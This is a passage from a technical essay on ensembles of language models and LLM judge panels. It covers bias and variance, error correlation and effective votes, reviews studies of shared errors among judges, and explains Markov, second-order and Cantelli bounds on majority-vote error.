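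Suppose there are two options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The central prediction is 0.75 rather than 0.7, because it is found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. The mean log loss of 0.40 splits into a bias of 0.29 and a variance of 0.11, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.28.

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that averaging log-probabilities leaves the bias in this split unchanged, but averaging the probabilities themselves can raise or lower it. In the example, averaging very many probabilities gives 0.7, which removes the variance but raises the bias from 0.29 to 0.36. If the other option is correct, the bias falls from 1.39 to 1.20, because the averaged probability gives that option 0.3 and the central prediction gives it 0.25. In tests on image classifiers, Gupta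 and colleagues found that averaging probabilities lowered the bias somewhat as well as the variance, and so gave a lower log loss than averaging log-probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues averaged probabilities, and their main result for ensembles uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the correct answer. Ordinary averaging does not change the bias under this score. When they repeated the analysis with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bias fell slightly as the ensembles grew. They attribute this to a tiny constant they added to the probabilities to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. But Gupta and colleagues' result implies that the bias could have changed even without the constant.

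### Where averaging should pay

If averaging samples from the same model leaves the bias unchanged, it can remove at most the share of the error given by error-incoherence. In the example where that share is 0.43, averaging nine samples lowers the squared error from 0.24 to about 0.148, and no number of samples can lower it below 0.136.

Hägele and colleagues' findings therefore suggest taking more samples where the reasoning is long. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, with at least 30 samples per question. Questions with longer average reasoning had a larger variance share, but they were also harder, so difficulty rather than length might have explained the difference. To check, they split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter ones, with similar accuracy.

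Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, raised accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The warning sign is therefore an answer that runs long by that model's own standards on that question, rather than more thinking in general. Questions that produce such answers are good candidates for extra samples, though they also take the most compute to sample again.

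On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error for larger models. On the hardest questions, that share tended to grow with model size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Where the trend holds, averaging removes a larger fraction of a large model's error on these questions than of a small model's.

Averaging also looks promising for questions asked in a language other than that of the original source. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Models answer questions about these facts less accurately in other languages. The study found that responses in the other language were mostly centred on the same answer but more widely scattered. If the knowledge did not carry over, they should have been centred on a different answer. Combining up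 to ten responses per question brought the answers in the two languages closer together. Piratla and colleagues estimate that scatter explains the gap for about 90% of these questions, and for about 95% of those on a multiple-choice test that mixed languages.

"Unbiased" here means centred on the answer the model gives in the source language. If that answer is wrong, combining responses makes the model more consistently wrong in both languages.

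Piratla and colleagues also looked at temperature zero, which seems to remove variance with less computation than averaging. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was founded, which was in 1992. At temperature zero the model always replied 1986, and at the default temperature its replies were 1991.7 ± 8.4. If 8.4 is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the expected squared error of a single reply is 36 at temperature zero and about 71 at the default temperature. Temperature zero is therefore better for a single reply, but the average of ten default replies has an expected squared error of only about 7. Averaging replies at temperature zero would not reduce the error, because every reply is wrong by the same 6 years. This is one illustrative question, and temperature zero need not add bias on others.

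Averaging helps much less when members repeat the same wrong answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a single chain of reasoning with a vote over several, using small open models. Voting raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on AMC competition problems. They attribute failures of voting to training data, habits and prompts that the members share, which lead several of them to the same wrong reasoning.

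### A fixed model and a retrained one

The variance in Hägele and colleagues' study comes from sampling and, for the multiple-choice tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt. It leaves out the variation from retraining the model with different data or a different random start, which classical variance includes. Gupta and colleagues prove that holding any such source of randomness fixed makes the estimated bias too high, on average, and the estimated variance too low by the same amount.

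Suppose that one training run produces a model that replies 104 or 108 with equal probability when the right answer is 100, and that another, equally likely run produces a model that replies 96 or 100 with equal probability. The squared bias is 36 for the first model and 4 for the second, which averages 20, and each model has a variance of 4. If we treat the training run as random too, the mean reply is 102, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 20. The expected squared error is 24 whether or not we treat the run as random. Averaging many samples from one of these models, picked at random, lowers the expected squared error to 20 on average, and averaging over many training runs lowers it to 4.

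Adding other models may therefore remove some of the error that counts as bias for a single model, if those models err in different directions. The evidence from Gupta and colleagues' image classifiers is mixed. Ensembles of networks with different depths had much less bias than ensembles with one depth. Their variance was higher, but they still did better overall than networks of a single depth with about as many parameters. Varying the width also lowered the bias, but it raised the variance enough to cancel the gain.

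## Measuring how often members fail together

The formula for the variance of an average includes *r*, the mean correlation between the errors of each pair of members. To estimate it, the builder runs every member on the same set of questions with known answers and counts how often their mistakes coincide.

### From a table of errors to effective votes

The starting point is a table with one row per question and one column per member, with a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The error correlation between two columns is their phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to zeros and ones. If two members have error rates *a* and *b*, and both are wrong on a share *c* of the questions, then

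φ = (*c* − *ab*)/√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, one member gets 200 wrong, another gets 300 wrong, and both are wrong on 120. Independent members would both be wrong on about 60, so phi is (0.12 − 0.06)/0.183, or 0.33. When the error rates differ, phi cannot reach 1. Even if the weaker member got every question wrong that the stronger one did, phi would be only 0.76.

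Nine members form 36 pairs, and the mean phi across those pairs is the estimate of *r*. The formula in the previous section converts this estimate into an effective number of votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, point out that this number exactly describes the variance of the members' average error only if their errors all have the same variance. For right and wrong answers, that means similar error rates.

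Correlation among members can also be measured without comparing them in pairs. The builder counts the votes on each question and divides the variance of this count by the variance that independent members would produce. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which five models had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.378 for independent models. The ratio is 3.1, so the five models are worth 5/3.1, or about 1.6, independent models. This calculation used the models' outputs instead of their errors, so it also counted agreement on right answers as correlation. For an ensemble, it is better to count wrong votes.

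### Checking the estimate

The mean can hide a cluster of members that nearly always fail together. One check is to divide *m* by the largest eigenvalue of the table of phi values for all pairs, with ones on the diagonal. If each member's errors are rescaled to a variance of 1, this eigenvalue is the largest variance that a weighted sum of the errors can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Equal weights give a variance of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, so the eigenvalue is at least this large, and the check never gives more votes than the formula does.

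Suppose that five of nine members make identical mistakes and the other four are independent. The mean phi is 10/36, or 0.28, which gives 2.8 effective votes. The largest eigenvalue is 5, so the check gives only 9/5, or 1.8. The difference between the two results is a sign of the cluster. But the check can miss clusters of equal size. If the nine members form three independent groups of three identical members, both methods give exactly 3 effective votes.

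To compute a confidence interval, the software draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original table. It then recomputes the effective number and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The software has to draw whole rows because drawing each member's results separately would destroy the overlap between members' failures. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for how the result might differ with other members or other kinds of question.

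Mistakes in the answer key look like shared errors. If every member is perfect but 5% of the key is wrong, all the members seem to fail on the same 5% of questions, and phi is 1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, includes an audit that flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the average error that the models shared on each question by only 5.3%. The study also found that, for one model, the errors of samples from the same run had a correlation of up to 0.65 on a given question, because different runs had used different versions of the prompt. The correlation almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for the run.

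### Wrong together, and wrong in the same way

Phi does not depend on which wrong answer the members give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both members of a pair got wrong, and counts how often they picked the same wrong option.

Two members can score high on one measure and low on the other. If they fail on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong options, their phi is 1 and their same-wrong-answer rate is 0. If their failures overlap only as much as chance predicts, but they choose the same wrong option whenever both fail, their phi is 0 and their rate is 1. Phi shows how often a second member will be right when the first is wrong, while the same-wrong-answer rate shows how often their wrong votes go to the same option. This affects the result of a vote. If three of five members are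 wrong and choose three different options, the two correct votes win, but if all three choose the same option, that option wins. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the rate is always 1 and can't be used to compare pairs of members.

Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If the models had picked wrong options at random, their answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

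Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 60% of the mistakes and the other two attract 20% each, two models with nothing else in common will agree on 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 44%, of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33% if they picked among the wrong options at random. The excess over the random baseline therefore includes the effect of tempting options as well as any similarity between the models.

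When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they had a developer or architecture in common. On Hugging Face, the rate was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture, other things being equal. On Helm, a shared developer added 2.2 points. By Kim and colleagues' coefficients, the rate is also higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on Helm. This may be partly because strong models make few careless mistakes, so misleading questions and faulty answer keys account for more of their errors.

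Models' names and makers can be a poor guide to how similar the models are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Correlation between models can also determine who gets rejected by every firm. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked at random. Some of the difference is not error, because good rankings should all place unsuitable applicants low.

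### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers often use language models as judges to label data or grade other models' output, and sometimes have a panel of judges vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how much such a panel adds. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B.

The main test used MNLI, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The sample had 1,000 questions, drawn equally from the thirds with low, medium and high disagreement among the labellers. Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 questions from each of two similar datasets and RewardBench, where the judge picks the better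 of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the 95% interval for the effective number was 2.07 to 2.31, and the estimate stabilized with 200 to 300 questions. The eigenvalue check gave 2.16. Correlations between pairs of judges varied widely, from 0.161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.603 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

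All nine judges gave the same label on 319 questions. That label was right on 90.9% of these, which implies that the judges agreed on a wrong label on the other 29. Independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong label. Agreement among these nine was therefore weaker evidence that a label was right than agreement among independent judges would be. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, including these 29.

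Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli also tested alternatives to a simple majority vote. One method estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, and another gives more weight to judges that did well on other questions with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights computed from the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

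Newer models also tend to fail together. Li and colleagues ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on samples from the same three language datasets and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. Solving the formula for mean phi gives values between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than for Kohli's nine judges.

The effective number depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues also measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among the 100 people. By this measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. A third measure, the participation ratio, replaces the mean correlation in the formula with the mean squared correlation. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the ratio tends to give a higher effective number. For the same right-or-wrong data, it gave 3.5, 4.4 and 3.8. The participation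 ratio describes how varied the errors are, but the variance of an average depends on the mean correlation, so the lower figures based on that correlation are the relevant ones for voting.

### How much of the correlation is difficulty?

Kohli argues that differences in difficulty between questions explain little of the result. Kohli split the questions into three groups by how much people disagreed on them, measured each judge's error rate in each group, and simulated independent judges with those error rates to predict their accuracy. Accounting for difficulty in this way explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten groups. In a second test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions in the same group. The mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the original value.

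Both tests assume that the questions people disagree about are the ones that are hard for models, but the correlation between disagreement among people and disagreement among the judges was only 0.30. Every model can get a question wrong even when its answer is clear to people. If each group mixes questions that are easy and hard for models, the simulation gives them all the same error rates and removes the differences in difficulty it should allow for. Kohli's list of limitations includes the type of task, the choice of prompts and the doubtful status of a "right" answer when people are split, but not this assumption.

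Differences in difficulty alone can reduce an ensemble to two effective votes. In the previous section's example, with 80% easier and 20% harder questions, nine samples were equivalent to 2.0 votes even though they were independent on every question. Similarly, in Kohli's comparison with people, ten labels drawn at random from the 100 human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The draws were independent on any given question, so all of the loss came from differences between questions.

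*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a model of voting in which members err independently on each question, and the error rate varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The mean error rate and the error correlation determine the curve. The paper tests the model on repeated samples from single judges, whose error correlations on one dataset ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. The model's predictions of the majority's accuracy were typically off by less than 1 percentage point, while predictions that ignored the correlation were off by 8 or 9.

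Kohli's nine judges had a mean error rate of 32.5% on MNLI. With this figure and the mean phi of 0.391, the same model gives:

| Out of 1,000 MNLI questions | Observed | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 290 | 288 |
| All nine judges wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Majority vote right | 720 | 710 |

The last figure should be slightly low, because with three possible labels a right answer can win with only four votes. Part of the match is built in, since the model's mean and correlation come from the data. Even so, the model reproduces the panel's accuracy almost exactly with judges that are independent on each question and differ from Kohli's simulated judges only in how strongly difficulty varies. The data therefore do not support the claim that shared difficulty explains little.

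In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers). They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and predicts the chance of a right answer from the two. When they left out difficulty, the models' remaining errors were strongly correlated. When they included it, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. These results do not show that difficulty explains all the shared errors. The paper also proves that any pattern of joint errors can be described as independent errors, given enough hidden properties of the questions, so a good fit is weak evidence about causes.

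The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, though, so if all the models share a misconception, the method will classify the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the remaining correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other developers, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared, because some of the questions that had looked hard were hard mainly for OpenAI's models. On the Hugging Face data, models grouped by family and contributor, which differences in skill did not explain, and Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of real dependence. For Helm, they conclude that the data cannot show whether the dependence is real.

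Numerical answers help separate shared error from shared difficulty because their errors have a direction. If a question is merely hard, independent estimates scatter more widely around the truth, but they are as likely to fall on opposite sides of it as on the same side. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found an error correlation across questions of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two samples from one model, so different models tended to miss in the same direction. Wider scatter cannot produce these correlations, but shared false beliefs can, and so can features of the questions that push every model the same way.

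Predicting how a vote will do on similar questions does not require knowing why members fail together, because the same table of errors gives the same prediction whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing how to improve the ensemble. A member with different training might correctly answer a question that misleads the others because of something in their common training data, but no choice of members will help if the question lacks information needed for the answer.

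### Panels against their average member and their best

Much of the dispute about panels arises because studies compare them with different baselines. The 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models did well, but Kohli observes that it compared them with the average judge, while Kohli compares them with the best one. Two further studies from 2026 show how much the choice of baseline matters.

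*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) had models check whether a product description supported a stated fact, such as the colour of a laptop stand. It used seven models with three prompts each, for a total of 21 judges.

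| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges on MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 judges | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

All three panels clearly beat their average member, so a panel is a sensible choice for someone who cannot tell which member is best. Finding the best member requires questions with known answers, and the best one can change with the task. The best member of Kohli's panel was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

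Picking the best member after seeing the results also overstates its accuracy. If nine judges all had a true accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of 0.39, the highest-scoring one would score nearly 2 points above 70% on a test of 1,000 questions. Luck of this size could account for much of the best judge's 2.5-point lead over the panel on AlphaNLI, but not for its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

The Colombian result shows how weaker members can outvote a strong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%, but its vote counted no more than that of each of the bottom five models, which all scored below 70%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Faults in the questions explain some of this agreement. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a resolution that the models had not been given, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also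 tended to choose a specific answer over options such as "none of the above".

The share of questions that at least one member gets right is an upper limit on what a perfect selector could achieve, and with many members and few options it is nearly always close to 100%. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, which does not by itself show, as Manrique and colleagues conclude, that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to recover it.

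In most other comparisons, the best member has done about as well as the ensemble or better. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges, and the best of its ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the median of their members' scores did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

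Correlated errors cause a further problem when the judges grade other models. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. The overrating was largest for models from the judge's own developer. A panel has the same problem to the extent that its members share mistakes with the models they grade.

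Of these studies, the Amazon study gives the strongest support for panels, because the vote beat the best of the 21 judges by 3.1 points. The mean error correlation was 0.36 (0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different models), so the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel with a low effective number of votes can therefore still improve usefully on its best member.

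The size of the gain is less certain, because the answer key depended partly on the panel. A program had generated each product description to fit a label. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the label without human review. The panel was therefore right by definition on those products. An expert decided the remaining labels. In a check of 400 accepted labels, an expert overturned 12, and the researchers estimate from this that about 2.1% of all the final labels are wrong.

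Correcting for this would lower the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%. The effect on the best judge depends on how it voted on the mislabelled products. If it made the same mistakes as the panel, its accuracy would fall to about 90.0% and the panel would keep its 3.1-point lead. If it was right on all of them, its accuracy would rise to about 94.2%, about 1 point above the panel's. The true difference is probably between these extremes, so the panel is probably still more accurate than the best judge, but by less than 3.1 points.

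## Bounding the probability of a wrong majority from variance alone

A table of errors gives the members' mean error rate and how often they fail together. These two figures set an upper bound on how often a majority vote can be wrong, whatever the cause of the errors.

Let *Z* be the share of members that are wrong on a randomly drawn question. When the vote returns a wrong answer, that answer has at least as many votes as the right one. The right answer therefore has at most half of the votes, so *Z* is at least 1/2. The vote's error rate is thus at most P(*Z* ≥ 1/2). With three or more possible answers, the error rate can be lower than this bound, because the right answer sometimes wins with less than half of the votes.

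### Three bounds

P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) is the average, over all questions, of a step function that is 0 when *Z* is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Any function of *Z* that is never below this step function has an average at least as large, so its average is an upper bound on P(*Z* ≥ 1/2).

The simplest such curve is the straight line 2*Z*, which gives Markov's bound:

P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2E[*Z*]

Here E stands for the average over questions, so the vote can be wrong at most twice as often as the average member. Squaring the line gives 4*Z*² and the second-order Markov bound, which Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, applied to voting:

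P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) ≤ 4E[*Z*²]

A parabola can also touch zero at a point *c* other than 0, as long as *c* is below 1/2 and the curve reaches 1 at 1/2. This is the approach of Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*:

P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) ≤ E[(*Z* − *c*)²]/(1/2 − *c*)²

Let *e* be the mean of *Z*, *v* its variance, and *d* = 1/2 − *e* the distance from the mean to one half. The mean error rate must be below 1/2. The numerator equals *v* + (*e* − *c*)², and the right-hand side is smallest when *c* = *e* − *v*/*d*. Substituting this value gives the Chebyshev–Cantelli bound, or Cantelli bound for short:

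P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) ≤ *v*/(*v* + *d*²)

Since *c* = 0 gives the second-order Markov bound, the Cantelli bound is never worse when the mean and variance are known exactly.

### The chance that two random members are both wrong

E[*Z*²] is the probability that two randomly picked members, possibly the same one twice, are both wrong on a random question. If a share *Z* of the members is wrong on a question, both picks are wrong with probability *Z*², and E[*Z*²] is the average of this probability over questions. Masegosa and colleagues call it the tandem loss.

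In the example with 80% easier and 20% harder questions, two different attempts are both wrong on 13.6% of questions. With nine votes, the two picks are the same vote one time in nine, and a single vote is wrong 24% of the time. The tandem loss is therefore 1/9 × 0.24 + 8/9 × 0.136, or 14.8%.

With only two possible answers, two members disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The first pick is wrong either together with the second or alone, and it is wrong alone in half of all disagreements. So the tandem loss equals the mean error rate minus half the disagreement rate. In the example, the mean error rate is 24% and half the disagreement rate of 18.5% is about 9.2%, which again gives a tandem loss of 14.8%.

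This is useful because measuring disagreement requires no answer key, but Masegosa and colleagues give a rule of thumb that unlabelled questions help only when their number exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled questions, more than a million unlabelled ones would be needed. The shortcut fails when there are more than two possible answers, because two wrong members can then disagree with each other. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the mean error rate was 18.7% and the disagreement rate was 27.4%. The shortcut would give a tandem loss of 4.9%, but the measured value was 7.7%.

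### When the second-order bounds are better than Markov's

The table below compares the bounds for three ensembles of nine members. The bounds for the nine judges use the mean error rate and correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports for MNLI. The third ensemble is invented, with a mean error rate of 20% and an error correlation of 0.05. Its actual vote error comes from the beta model in the previous section.

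| | 80/20 example | Nine judges on MNLI | Weakly correlated members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 24% | 32.5% | 20% |
| Effective votes | 2.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Markov | 48% | 65% | 40% |
| Second-order Markov | 59% | 82% | 26% |
| Cantelli | 57% | 77% | 22% |
| Actual vote error | 20% | 28% | about 4.5% |

Markov's bound ignores correlation altogether, yet it is the best of the three for the first two ensembles. Wu and colleagues prove that both second-order bounds beat it if the tandem loss is less than half the mean error rate, and lose to it if the tandem loss is more than half. For members with similar error rates, this condition translates into a minimum effective number of votes:

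*k* > 2(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

The right-hand side is 2 when errors are very rare and grows with the error rate, so an ensemble with two effective votes or fewer never meets the condition. The right-hand side is 2.9 for the 80/20 example and 3.9 for the nine judges, and neither meets the condition.

Many panels of language models are near this limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of judges' shared errors, reports one case on each side of it. Ten judges had a mean error correlation of 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective votes, so the second-order bounds are better than Markov's if the judges' mean error rate is below about 30%. A group of more accurate frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges gives more than 1.8 effective votes, so Markov's bound is always better.

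### From exact averages to test data

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, calls these results oracle bounds. They use the true mean error rate and tandem loss, and a builder has only estimates from a finite test. Masegosa and colleagues allow for chance in the test with a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of bound that holds for all possible voting weights at once. Suppose the members answer *n* questions and *T* is the tandem loss measured on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every λ between 0 and 2,

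vote error ≤ 4 × [*T*/(1 − λ/2) + (2*KL* + ln(2√*n*/δ))/(λ(1 − λ/2)*n*)]

*KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights the builder chooses and a set of weights fixed before the test. It is zero if the builder fixes equal weights in advance and keeps them, and grows as the chosen weights concentrate on fewer members. The builder can pick the λ that gives the lowest result.

Wu and colleagues do the same for the parabola with an adjustable point *c*. They put an upper confidence limit *U* on the tandem loss and a limit *L* on the mean error rate:

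vote error ≤ (*U* − 2*cL* + *c*²)/(1/2 − *c*)²

*U* is the expression in square brackets above, with 4√*n* in place of 2√*n* because two estimates must now hold at once. For positive *c*, *L* is a lower limit equal to (1 − γ/2) times the measured mean error rate, minus (*KL* + ln(4√*n*/δ))/(γ*n*), for any positive γ. For negative *c*, *L* is an upper limit of the same form as *U*, but with the mean error rate in place of the tandem loss and *KL* in place of 2*KL*. Unlike the ordinary Cantelli formula, this version has no estimated quantities in its denominator, where small errors can change the result greatly.

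The allowance for chance is large. For the weakly correlated ensemble, suppose that a test of 1,000 questions happens to measure the true values exactly. At 95% confidence and with equal weights, the second-order Markov bound rises from 26% to 41%, and the Cantelli bound rises from 22% to 42% in Wu and colleagues' version. With 10,000 questions, both are about 30%. Most of the Cantelli bound's advantage therefore disappears when the values have to be estimated.

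### What the experiments found

Masegosa and colleagues tested their bound on random forests of 100 trees, using 17 data sets of about 3,000 to 70,000 examples. They repeated each experiment 50 times. Five of the data sets show the range of results:

| Data set | Actual vote error | Markov | Second-order Markov | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless | 0.13% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| MNIST | 3.1% | 39.6% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
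| Letter | 3.6% | 41.5% | 46.6% | 83.7% |
| Adult | 16.9% | 45.2% | 57.9% | 88.8% |
| Protein | 33.0% | above 100% | above 100% | above 100% |

The second-order Markov bound was the tightest on 5 of the 17 data sets, and Markov's bound was the tightest on most of the others. The Cantelli bound, in its ordinary form, was looser than the second-order Markov bound wherever either was below 100%, even though it is at least as tight in theory. Part of the reason is specific to how Masegosa and colleagues tested the trees. They tested each tree on the examples left out of its random resample, so about a third of the data was available to test any one tree, but only about a ninth to test any given pair.

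The second-order bounds were more useful for choosing weights than for predicting the error. When Masegosa and colleagues chose the trees' weights by minimising Markov's bound, nearly all the weight went to a few of the best trees, and the error on MNIST rose from 3.1% to 16.0%. Minimising the second-order bound spread the weight over many trees, and the error was 3.2%. This fits the theory, because Markov's bound does not take into account whether members make the same mistakes.

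Wu and colleagues also tried ensembles of seven classifiers of different kinds, which more closely resemble a panel of different language models. On the Letter data set, an equal vote was wrong on 6.9% of examples and the best member on 6.7%. Weights from the second-order Markov bound lowered the error to 5.4%. On Sensorless, the equal vote was wrong on 18.2% of examples and the best member on only 2.1%. With weights from the same method, the best member in effect determined the vote, and the error was also 2.1%. Yet Markov's bound was the tightest on all 17 data sets, so the bound that gives the lowest guarantee does not always lead to the best vote.

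### What the bounds require of the data

The test questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions the ensemble will face. A hundred questions about one document may give far less information than a hundred independent ones. The builder also needs correct answers to the test questions, and must not have used those questions to train or select the members. The builder can use them to choose how much weight each member gets, because the *KL* term accounts for that choice.

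Keeping the distribution fixed is hard with language models. For a judge that monitors another model's output, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) requires the other model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of incoming prompts to stay the same between the test and later use. If a change to any of these alters the distribution, the guarantee no longer applies and the builder has to compute a new one.

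The builder of a language model ensemble can often use a simpler method, which is to count the wrong votes directly on new questions that all the models answer. In a random forest, nearly every example has helped to train some of the trees, so there may be no unused data on which to test the whole vote. The panel of nine judges was wrong on 280 of 1,000 MNLI questions, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 30% on its error rate for questions drawn in the same way. Markov's bound for the panel is 65%, even before any allowance for sampling error. Bounds from the mean and variance are useful mainly when someone has published only summary figures, when different members answered different questions, or when the builder wants a guarantee that covers many possible weights.

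### One variance, and vote errors from 3% to 45%

All of these bounds are loose because ensembles with the same mean and variance can have very different vote errors, and more data would not change that.

In the 80/20 example, *Z* has a mean of 0.24 and a variance of 0.0784, and the vote error with very many votes is about 20%. A different set of yes-or-no questions can have the same mean and variance. Suppose the model is always right on 55.2% of them, always wrong on 3.2%, and has an error rate of 1/2 on the remaining 41.6%. The mean is 0.416 × 0.5 + 0.032 = 0.24, and E[*Z*²] is 0.416 × 0.25 + 0.032 = 0.136, so the variance is 0.136 − 0.24² = 0.0784.

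If the error rate in the middle group is just below 1/2, a large vote gets all of those questions right and is wrong on only 3.2% of all questions. If it is just above 1/2, the vote gets them all wrong and its error is 44.8%. In both cases, the mean and variance can be made arbitrarily close to 0.24 and 0.0784, and the error correlation is about 0.43, as in the 80/20 example.

These are the extreme values. Between 0 and 1, the curve 3*Z* − 2*Z*² never runs below the step at 1/2, and the curve 2*Z*² − *Z* never runs above it. Taking averages gives:

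2E[*Z*²] − E[*Z*] ≤ P(*Z* ≥ 1/2) ≤ 3E[*Z*] − 2E[*Z*²]

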